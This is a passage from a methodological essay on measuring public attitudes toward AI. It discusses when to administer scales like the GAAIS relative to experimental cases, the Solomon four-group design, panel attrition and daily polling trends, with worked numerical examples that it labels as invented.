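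A much larger test found some distortion. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports six short experiments on subjects such as foreign aid and genetically modified food, with 13,163 US adults taking part. For each person, two of the six experiments, chosen at random, measured the opinion once, and the other four measured it twice. Repeating the six experiments across three samples gave 18 comparisons. The effect was smaller with two measurements in 16 of them, and 20% smaller on average (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%).

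The gain in precision usually outweighs this loss. Suppose that negative cases lower attitude scores by 0.2 standard deviations and that asking first shrinks this to 0.16. Suppose also that scores before and after correlate at 0.7, about the retest figure for the Persian GAAIS. With 200 people per group, the typical error of the estimated effect is 0.10 if researchers ask only afterwards. If they ask first and adjust for the earlier score, it is

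$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,(1-0.7^2)}{200} + 0.04^2} \approx 0.08$$

including the bias of 0.04. Only above about 600 people per group would asking once give the more accurate estimate.

The effects shrank slightly more when more questions separated the two measurements, so padding a survey with unrelated questions is unlikely to solve the problem. Many participants couldn't have been deliberately consistent, because half of those whose answers changed said their opinion had stayed the same. The shrinkage was concentrated among people who correctly reported whether their opinion had changed, which suggests that consistency plays some part. But this comparison groups people by an answer they gave after the treatment, which Jordan and colleagues warn could alone have produced the pattern.

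These experiments repeated the outcome question. Researchers who only want to know whether cases affect AI's critics and admirers differently need the scale just once, beforehand. In almost every case, Sheagley and Clifford (2025) found no difference in results between measuring such a moderator immediately before the treatment and measuring it in an earlier survey. In *Where to place sensitive questions*, d'Urso, Bonilla and Bogdanowicz (2025) note that the exception was racial resentment, a measure of attitudes to Black Americans.

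d'Urso and colleagues then examined questions about prejudice in four studies, which placed them before the treatment, after it or in an earlier survey. Placement didn't change the average answers to these questions, and it mostly left the treatment's effect unchanged. It did sometimes alter how that effect varied with prejudice, though rarely enough to change a study's conclusion. Christiani, Kelly and Morgan (2026), in *Measuring racial attitudes pre-treatment in survey experiments*, found no widespread bias from asking about race first, but did find some when the questions bluntly asked people to endorse stereotypes.

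The GAAIS is blunt too, and its items are about the same subject as the cases. But few people are embarrassed to dislike AI, so respondents have less reason to watch their answers than with questions about race. None of these experiments used an AI attitude scale, so the 20% is only a rough guide.

### What each design can show

| Design | What it can show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scale first, same session | Baseline attitudes, and whether the cases affect critics and admirers differently | Possible priming |
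| Scale first, earlier session | The same, with less risk of priming | Some people don't return |
| Scale before or after the cases, at random | How far the cases move the average score | Only half the sample has a baseline score |
| Control group with other cases | How far the harm in the cases moves the average score | More participants, and no individual baselines |
| Mix of good and bad cases | Attitudes after a more balanced picture | Doesn't recover the baseline |
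| Delayed follow-up under a different name | Whether a change lasts | Dropout and deception |
| Parallel questions about humans or another technology | Whether people have soured on everything | A longer survey that is harder to interpret |

**An earlier session.** *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* cautions that the promised gains in precision assume the design loses no participants. With a correlation of 0.7 between the two scores, a team could lose nearly half its sample between sessions and still match the precision of asking only afterwards. But the people who return may be unusually interested in AI. Researchers should assign the cases at the start of the second session, so that earlier dropouts can't unbalance the groups.

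Randomly assigning participants to complete the scale before or after the cases is the easiest improvement to a study in which everyone reads the same cases, because it needs no new material. Suppose 100 people complete the scale before the cases and average 3.1, while another 100 complete it afterwards and average 2.8. The cases have lowered the score by about 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. Comparing how much the two groups blame the AI also shows whether answering the scale first affected those judgements.

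Random placement is less helpful for finding out whom the cases affect most. Blackwell and colleagues reanalyse a Kenyan experiment that asked people how secure their land rights were, either before or after they heard a campaign speech about land. In both halves of the sample, the speech seemed more persuasive to people who felt insecure than to those who felt secure, but the difference was statistically significant only with the halves combined. Even with random placement, researchers can't establish the direction of such a difference without further assumptions, for example that priming changes only a small share of answers.

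The right control case depends on the research question. As with the office assistant, a story about an AI that works normally isolates the effect of the harm. Comparing the harmful hiring program with a human recruiter who also rejects women shows whether it matters that an AI caused the harm.

Researchers can't assume that showing participants three AI successes will cancel out the effect of showing them three failures, because nobody knows in advance whether the effects are equally large. Some researchers instead show each person a harmful case and an ordinary one, and measure attitudes after each. For example, a study could have a random half of the participants read the harmful case first.

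| Order | Score after first case | Score after second case |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, then ordinary | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Ordinary, then harmful | 3.1 | 2.8 |

After the first case, the harmful account has lowered scores by 0.3. After the second case, the difference is only 0.1, because people who began with the harmful account are still thinking about it. Averaging the two gives 0.2, which understates the effect by a third.

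Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that this average is correct only if the first case influences the second score equally in both orders. Testing for unequal influence does not reliably detect it. When they subtracted 0.20 points from the second answers in one order of a real experiment, the test still did not detect a problem. They recommend arguing from the subject matter that the influence is equal, and reporting how large a difference in influence would overturn the result. Equal influence is hard to defend here, since a story about harm probably stays in people's minds longer than one about a program doing its job. The scores after the first case are still a valid experiment by themselves.

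A delayed follow-up like Margalit and Raviv's makes demand effects and temporary reminders less likely explanations. Researchers have to tell participants about the deception afterwards and check whether people who read the harmful cases were less likely to return.

**Parallel questions.** Manoli and colleagues asked about humans as well as AIs, and a team could also ask about nuclear power. If the cases lower ratings of AI by 0.3 and ratings of nuclear power by 0.1, then 0.2 of the drop is specific to AI. But the 0.1 may be a real loss of trust in technology and not just a bad mood, in which case subtracting it understates the effect on attitudes to AI. Comparing AI with humans may exaggerate the effect, because reading about a biased program may make human recruiters look better.

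### The Solomon four-group design

Researchers can measure the effects of reading the cases and of completing the scale beforehand by randomising both. The psychologist Richard Solomon proposed this design in 1949. Half of the participants, chosen at random, complete the scale at the start. Half of each resulting group, again chosen at random, then read the negative cases, while the rest read neutral ones. Everyone completes the scale at the end. Here are invented final scores on the Negative GAAIS, where higher scores are more favourable.

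| | Negative cases | Neutral cases | Effect of the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale at start and end | 2.8 | 3.1 | −0.3 |
| Scale at end only | 2.7 | 3.1 | −0.4 |

The cases lowered scores by 0.3 among people who had already answered the scale and by 0.4 among those who hadn't. Asking first therefore shrank the effect by 0.1, or a quarter. Both neutral groups averaged 3.1, so asking first didn't shift scores by itself. The 0.4 figure is the better estimate of how the cases affect people who haven't just thought about their attitude to AI. Researchers can use the pretested half to study whether the cases affect critics and admirers differently.

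The weakness of this design is that it needs many participants. With 100 people per group and a standard deviation of 0.76, the 95% confidence interval around the estimated change of 0.1 runs from about −0.2 to 0.4, so asking first might have changed nothing or removed most of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.1, a study needs about 1,800 people per group, or 7,200 in all. Jordan and colleagues randomised both parts this way, and even with their large samples, only six of the 18 differences were individually significant. A team studying AI harm with a few hundred participants would do better to choose one time for the scale and use existing evidence to judge the likely distortion.

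### Did the cases change how an item works?

A control group also lets researchers test measurement invariance between people who read the negative cases and people who didn't. As in comparisons between countries, the researchers first constrain the loadings to be equal across groups, and then the intercepts as well. Invariance between countries may fail because of translation or culture. Here the groups differ only by chance and by what they read, so if invariance fails, the cases are the likely cause.

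Suppose the intercepts differ for one item, "I think artificially intelligent systems make many errors", so that people who read the cases agree with it more than people in the control group with the same underlying attitude. In a made-up example, the reversed score on this item falls by 0.9 points and the other seven Negative items fall by 0.1 each. Removing the errors item halves the drop in the subscale mean, from 0.2 to 0.1.

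Most of the change on that item concerns errors specifically, so researchers shouldn't count it as a change in general attitude. They can let the item's intercept differ between groups and compare the underlying attitudes, or report the subscale mean with and without the item.

If the errors item has a higher loading after the cases, meaning that it follows the other items more closely, readers may have started to judge AI as a whole by how reliable it is. The subscale would then have a slightly different meaning in each group, so its correlations with trust or blame would not be strictly comparable.

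Here too, the test misses a shift that all the items share, and it can also flag the wrong items. If the cases cover errors, spying, discrimination and unethical companies, most of the subscale may shift together, and the few unaffected items will then appear to be the ones that changed. Even if the scale passes the test, a score collected after the cases does not measure baseline attitude.

### Prior attitudes in the As-If Machine experiments

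Two recent experiments show what researchers can do when they measure attitudes first. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied whether writing a story with an AI system makes a distant risk feel closer. Participants described their circumstances, and the system wrote the start of a story about their own life, such as one in which they wait 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to science funding. They continued the story while the AI suggested phrases. Other participants read an expert-written story on the same issue, or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

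The first experiment had 1,007 participants, and the second, about a cyberattack on satellites, had 894. Writing with the AI made the risk feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. To test whether this effect depended on how much participants liked AI, the researchers gave them the four-item AIAS-4 before the treatment, so the writing session couldn't affect the scores. The order mattered because participants in the first experiment complained most often about unsuitable AI suggestions. If the scale had come last, annoyed participants might have rated AI lower, and the analysis would have mixed their prior attitude with their opinion of the writing assistant.

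Prior attitude toward AI did not detectably change the system's effect on how close the risks felt or on participants' policy views. For each standard deviation increase in liking AI, the estimated effect changed by between −0.14 and 0.09 standard deviations, and none of the eight estimates was significant. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that the system doesn't require favourable views of AI to have an effect, and they also found effects among people who scored below the midpoint of the scale.

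That is good evidence that the system works for some people who are unenthusiastic about AI, but weaker evidence that attitude makes no difference. The reported p-values are all at least 0.12, which implies a standard error of at least 0.09 for the estimate of −0.14. The 95% confidence interval therefore extends to −0.32 or beyond, and an effect of that size would be nearly as large as the 0.36 advantage over the expert's story.

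The AIAS-4 has no items about risk, so the result also applies more to people who see little use in AI than to people who fear it. The stories weren't about AI causing harm either. A person's view of AI may matter much more when they read about a dangerous chatbot than when they write about satellites.

An experiment can still be biased even if the scale is given at the right time. The researchers excluded people who reported technical errors, which could happen only in the two groups that used the writing system. If people who struggle with technology ran into more errors, the exclusions would have removed more of them from those two groups than from the group that read the expert's story.

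### When the data already exist

Researchers who have already given the scale last can still compare average scores between randomised groups, but they shouldn't use the score as a control or moderator in their main analyses. They can safely use age instead, or attitude answers that the survey company collected before the study.

If everyone read the same negative cases, a short calculation can show how different the baseline might have been. With a Negative mean of 2.80 and a standard deviation of 0.76, the baseline would have been about 2.95 if the cases lowered scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and about 3.10 if they lowered them by 0.4. These figures are only illustrations. Adding 0.15 to everyone's score would not correct for the effect of the cases, since they probably affected some people more than others and may have raised a few scores.

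To get a better estimate, the team needs to recruit new participants from the same source and randomly assign them to complete the scale before or after the same cases. With about 400 people in each group, this can show how far the original average probably moved, but not what each original participant would have scored before the cases. The team could also contact the original participants again a few weeks later, but their new scores will reflect anything they learned from the cases and still remember.

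d'Urso and colleagues advise researchers who measure sensitive attitudes after a treatment to discuss that choice openly. In a study of AI harm, the article should state the order of the tasks wherever it reports the score, including in the abstract. It should also print the cases and the mean of each item, so that readers can see whether the drop comes from items that repeat the cases. An accurate sentence would be: "After reading three accounts of AI failures, participants averaged 2.80 on the Negative GAAIS, where higher scores are more favourable; we did not measure their attitudes beforehand." If the score correlates with blame, the article can report the correlation, but not that disliking AI led participants to blame it.

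## Does bad news about AI outside the laboratory move the scores?

Participants who complete a scale before reading any cases have still read the news. Someone who answers the GAAIS in the week of a chatbot scandal has already read about a negative case that the researchers didn't choose. A baseline score is therefore always specific to the date when it was collected.

*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024; updated June 2026) shows how much scores can vary with the date. Every day since 18 April 2024, 11 new American adults have taken an automated survey and rated their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a scale from −3 to +3. The mean was 0.99 over the first 30 days and 0.46 over the last 30, which ended in May 2026. In the best-fitting pair of straight lines, support rises by 0.41 points a year until 18 April 2025 and then falls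 by 0.98 points a year.

An earlier version, *Americans' Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024), covers the first 4,067 respondents and concludes that support had increased. At 11 respondents a day, the survey would have reached that number around the end of April 2025, almost exactly when support peaked. The conclusion was correct for that period, but it would have been a badly outdated baseline a year later.

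Individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, judging from the published comparison of men and women. The fitted fall since April 2025 is about 1.1 points, or two-thirds of a standard deviation. That is much more than the 0.2 standard deviations by which one harmful case probably lowers a general-attitude score. But the fall is in answers to a single item about policy, and news of AI harm is only one possible cause. Politics is another, because Republicans have supported AI development more than Democrats since December 2024, the month after the US election.

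The influence of the news is clearer in respondents' explanations. Jones invited them to write a few sentences about their answer, and the odds that an explanation mentioned water or electricity grew about 6.5-fold each year. People rarely discover a data centre's water use for themselves, so most who mentioned it had probably read or heard about it. That doesn't show that the information changed their minds, because people who already disliked AI may have just picked up a new argument.

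### Repeated samples and panels

There is much less evidence on the GAAIS itself. Between Schepman and Rodway's first two studies, the Positive mean stayed at 3.60 and the Negative mean rose from 2.93 to 3.10, which indicates less worry. If answers varied equally in both samples, the 95% confidence interval for that rise is about 0 to 0.34 points. The first sample also included only employees, so the rise is weak evidence that British opinion of AI had improved.

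Researchers would need mean scores on the same ten items in every year to extend the record with the 2022 and 2024 samples that Schepman and Rodway used for the short form. They would also have to adjust for differences in who took part, because the 2024 sample was representative of the UK and the first was not.

A panel avoids the problem of changing samples by questioning the same people repeatedly. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a research institute in Tübingen, ran a panel called "Evolution of AI perceptions", surveying US adults six times between September 2024 and July 2025 (Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, 2026, *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*). All six waves included the ATTARI-12. The institute's *Database API Reference* lists alphas from 0.92 to 0.95 but no means, though anyone can calculate them from the released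 data.

The team's published findings concern narrower questions. In *From Tools to Companions*, Luther and Sarigül predicted that people would increasingly see AI as a social actor, but found that they increasingly saw it as a tool. Intention to use AI started high and declined, with a small upturn. A score that starts near the top has more room to fall than to rise, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that participants became disillusioned.

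Klein and Utz (2026), in *Tool or social actor*, used four of the waves to study how credible people find the AI they use. Within a single wave, enjoyment and perceived intelligence helped to explain why people who saw their AI as a tool rated its credibility differently from people who saw it as a social actor. They found no support for that explanation when they followed changes within the same person over time. Similarly, if people who use AI report seeing less risk in it in a one-off poll, it doesn't follow that a person who starts using it will become less worried.

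The panel also leaves out AI's firmest opponents. The questionnaire, the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *AI Trends_Wave3*, screens out anyone who neither uses language-based AI nor is open to using it. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025) reports that the panel shrank from 1,007 participants in the first wave to 514 in the last, while the share of AI users rose from 76% to 89%. The number of users fell from about 766 to 459, and the number of non-users from 241 to 55. Some non-users had probably started using AI and others had dropped out, but these totals don't show how many did each. A rise in the average attitude could likewise come from participants changing their minds or from those with less favorable views dropping out.

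Two months between waves is also too long to isolate the effect of one news story. It helps to measure the news as well. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) combine a longitudinal survey in the Netherlands with a computer analysis of news about ChatGPT. They note that there is little evidence on the media's role in moral panics about technology. In Germany, the research centre CAIS designed a monitor that pairs a monthly survey on AI with a monthly analysis of the 34 largest print and online media. With data like these, researchers can check whether worry rises after months with more reports of harm. Even then, an outside event such as a wave of layoffs could cause both the reports and the worry.

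### More harm than good, or both?

Recent polls give very different impressions depending on whether they ask about risk and benefit separately. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 American adults in October 2025 one question about risk and one about benefit, each with five answer options. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) instead reports whether people think AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both.

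| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Eom and colleagues | "How risky do you think artificial intelligence will be for… society?" | 85.6% at least somewhat risky |
| Eom and colleagues | "How beneficial do you think artificial intelligence will be for… society?" | 75.0% at least somewhat beneficial |
| Gallup | Harm compared with good (paraphrased) | 39% more harm, 52% equal, 9% more good |

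In the first poll, the two percentages add up to 160.6, so at least 60.6% of respondents called AI both risky and beneficial. The Gallup question can't identify these people, because a respondent who sees great risk and considerable benefit chooses "more harm than good", and so does one who sees slight risk and no benefit. Only 25% of the first sample rated AI as less than somewhat beneficial. If the two samples held similar views, at least 14 of Gallup's 39 percentage points would come from people who see some benefit in AI. This figure is rough because the polls took place at different times with different people. A question without the "equal" option would hide even more, because the 52% who chose it would have to pick a side.

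The balance between perceived risk and benefit also depends on whom the question is about. On a scale from 1 to 5, the means for society in Eom and colleagues' data are 3.51 for risk and 3.00 for benefit. For "you personally" they are 2.81 and 2.91, so expected benefit is slightly higher. Quotations of this poll should use the answer labels in the table, where the top two options are "mostly risky" and "very risky". The summary's wording, "very or extremely risky", makes the 48.6% who chose them for society sound more alarmed than they were.

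Opinion also varies by area of life. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 US adult citizens whether they thought AI has had a positive impact, a negative impact or no real impact on various things. For healthcare and medicine, 43% answered positive and 23% negative. For schooling and education, 29% answered positive and 43% negative.

Different questions can produce opposite trends. The share of people telling Gallup that AI does "more harm than good" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, before rising to 39% in 2026. Yet *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* reports more worry about AI in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. Americans may have become both more worried about AI and more impressed by its benefits, although the surveys also differ in their samples.

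Attitudes toward AI have recently soured most among young people. Among adults under 30, the share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in one year. Jones found a steeper decline in support among younger respondents too. An experiment on students may therefore start from a baseline that is lower than the national one and changing faster.

All these figures are from the United States. In *What Does the Public Think About AI*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) note that people in China and India are often more positive than people in Western countries, and warn against generalising from one region to another. They also criticise the field for lacking high-quality tracking studies and making limited use of validated measures. The second criticism applies to the polls above, none of which uses a published attitude scale.

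### Just before and just after an incident

Sometimes a real incident happens during a survey, and researchers can compare people who answered just before it with people who answered just after. In a study of AI news, the difference between the two groups would be the result of interest. Pew Research Center regards such events mainly as a problem, because its international fieldwork can take more than eight weeks in some countries and an event may make early and late answers less comparable.

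The comparison requires that interview dates be unrelated to attitudes. Keen people often answer a survey on the first day and reluctant ones after several reminders. Suppose that AI enthusiasts average 3.5 on the Negative GAAIS and sceptics 2.7, with high scores favourable as usual. If 60% of those who answer before an incident are enthusiasts, but only 40% of those who answer afterwards, the means are

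$$0.6 \times 3.5 + 0.4 \times 2.7 = 3.18 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.4 \times 3.5 + 0.6 \times 2.7 = 3.02$$

A negative incident involving AI can change who answers a survey, for instance if people who are angry about AI become more willing to take one. The average score can then drop even though nobody has changed their mind. If it drops by 0.16 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations, that is as large as the effect one would expect from a single negative case.

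Even if the two groups are alike, researchers must assume that nothing else shifted opinion at the same time and that attitudes were not already falling. Some respondents will also have missed the news, so the comparison shows the incident's effect on the public as a whole, which is smaller than its effect on those who heard about it. Bertoli, of IE University in Madrid, formally analyses the biases in these comparisons, including those that use quotas, panels or a fresh sample each day, and proposes a modified panel called the dual randomized survey.

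No study of this kind seems to have been published on general attitudes to AI. The daily American survey comes closest to providing suitable data. Jones publishes the individual answers and invites a random selection of people each day, which makes the interview date much less likely to depend on attitudes. Respondents also say whether most people can be trusted. If those answers shifted after an AI incident as much as support for AI did, the sample had probably changed.

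However, the daily samples are too small to detect any but the largest effects. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations requires 394 people per group, which at 11 people a day would take 36 days before the incident and 36 days after. Other AI stories will break in that time. The background decline since April 2025 would also lower the mean by about 0.1 points, or 0.06 standard deviations, between the two periods. Researchers would have to subtract this decline, and could easily overestimate or underestimate it.

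The turning point in April 2025 can't be tied to a particular incident either. Its standard error is 19 days, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about mid-March to late May, and plenty of AI news appeared in those ten weeks. The model also fits a change of direction, whereas one shocking story would more likely cause a sudden drop, perhaps followed by a recovery.

### Why usefulness and risk can rise together

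More people are using AI, but opinion of it is worsening. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of US adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found in March 2026 that use was rising and that a growing number of people thought AI did more harm than good in their daily lives.

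This can happen even if using AI makes people like it. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, cite German research in which people who knew more about AI saw less risk and more benefit. Users can be less worried than non-users in every year while the whole population becomes more worried, as in the following invented example, which uses the Rutgers shares of 50% and 72%. Usefulness and risk run from 1 to 5, and here a high risk score means more perceived risk.

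| | Share of people | Usefulness | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First survey** | | | |
| Users | 50% | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Non-users | 50% | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Everyone | 100% | 3.15 | 3.40 |
| **Second survey** | | | |
| Users | 72% | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Non-users | 28% | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Everyone | 100% | 3.44 | 3.71 |

Between the surveys, news about AI harm raises everyone's perceived risk by 0.4, and people who start using AI come to see it as existing users do. Average usefulness rises by 0.29 and average risk by 0.31. On the GAAIS, the Positive mean would go up and the Negative mean would go down. A poll that asked only whether AI does more harm than good might find almost no change, because the gap between risk and usefulness grows only from 0.25 to 0.28.

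Using AI can also raise perceived risk directly. Someone who drafts reports with a chatbot learns that it saves an afternoon, and may start to wonder how long their employer will need a person for the job. According to a University of South Carolina survey report, "familiarity cuts both ways," and people in knowledge and creative work, who are more exposed to automation, are especially alert to job losses.

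If some people mainly gain experience with AI and others mainly read about its harms, perceived risk should come to predict perceived benefit less well. The Tübingen panel provides weak evidence of this. The team combined risks and opportunities in one score, whose alpha fell from 0.64 in the first wave to 0.39 in the fifth and 0.48 in the sixth. More careless answering is probably not the only reason, because the alpha of the ATTARI-12 rose slightly. However, the drop is evidence of a weaker link only if the team reverse-scored the risk items correctly, and the same documentation lists an alpha of −0.77 for an unrelated scale, which usually means that somebody forgot to reverse an item.
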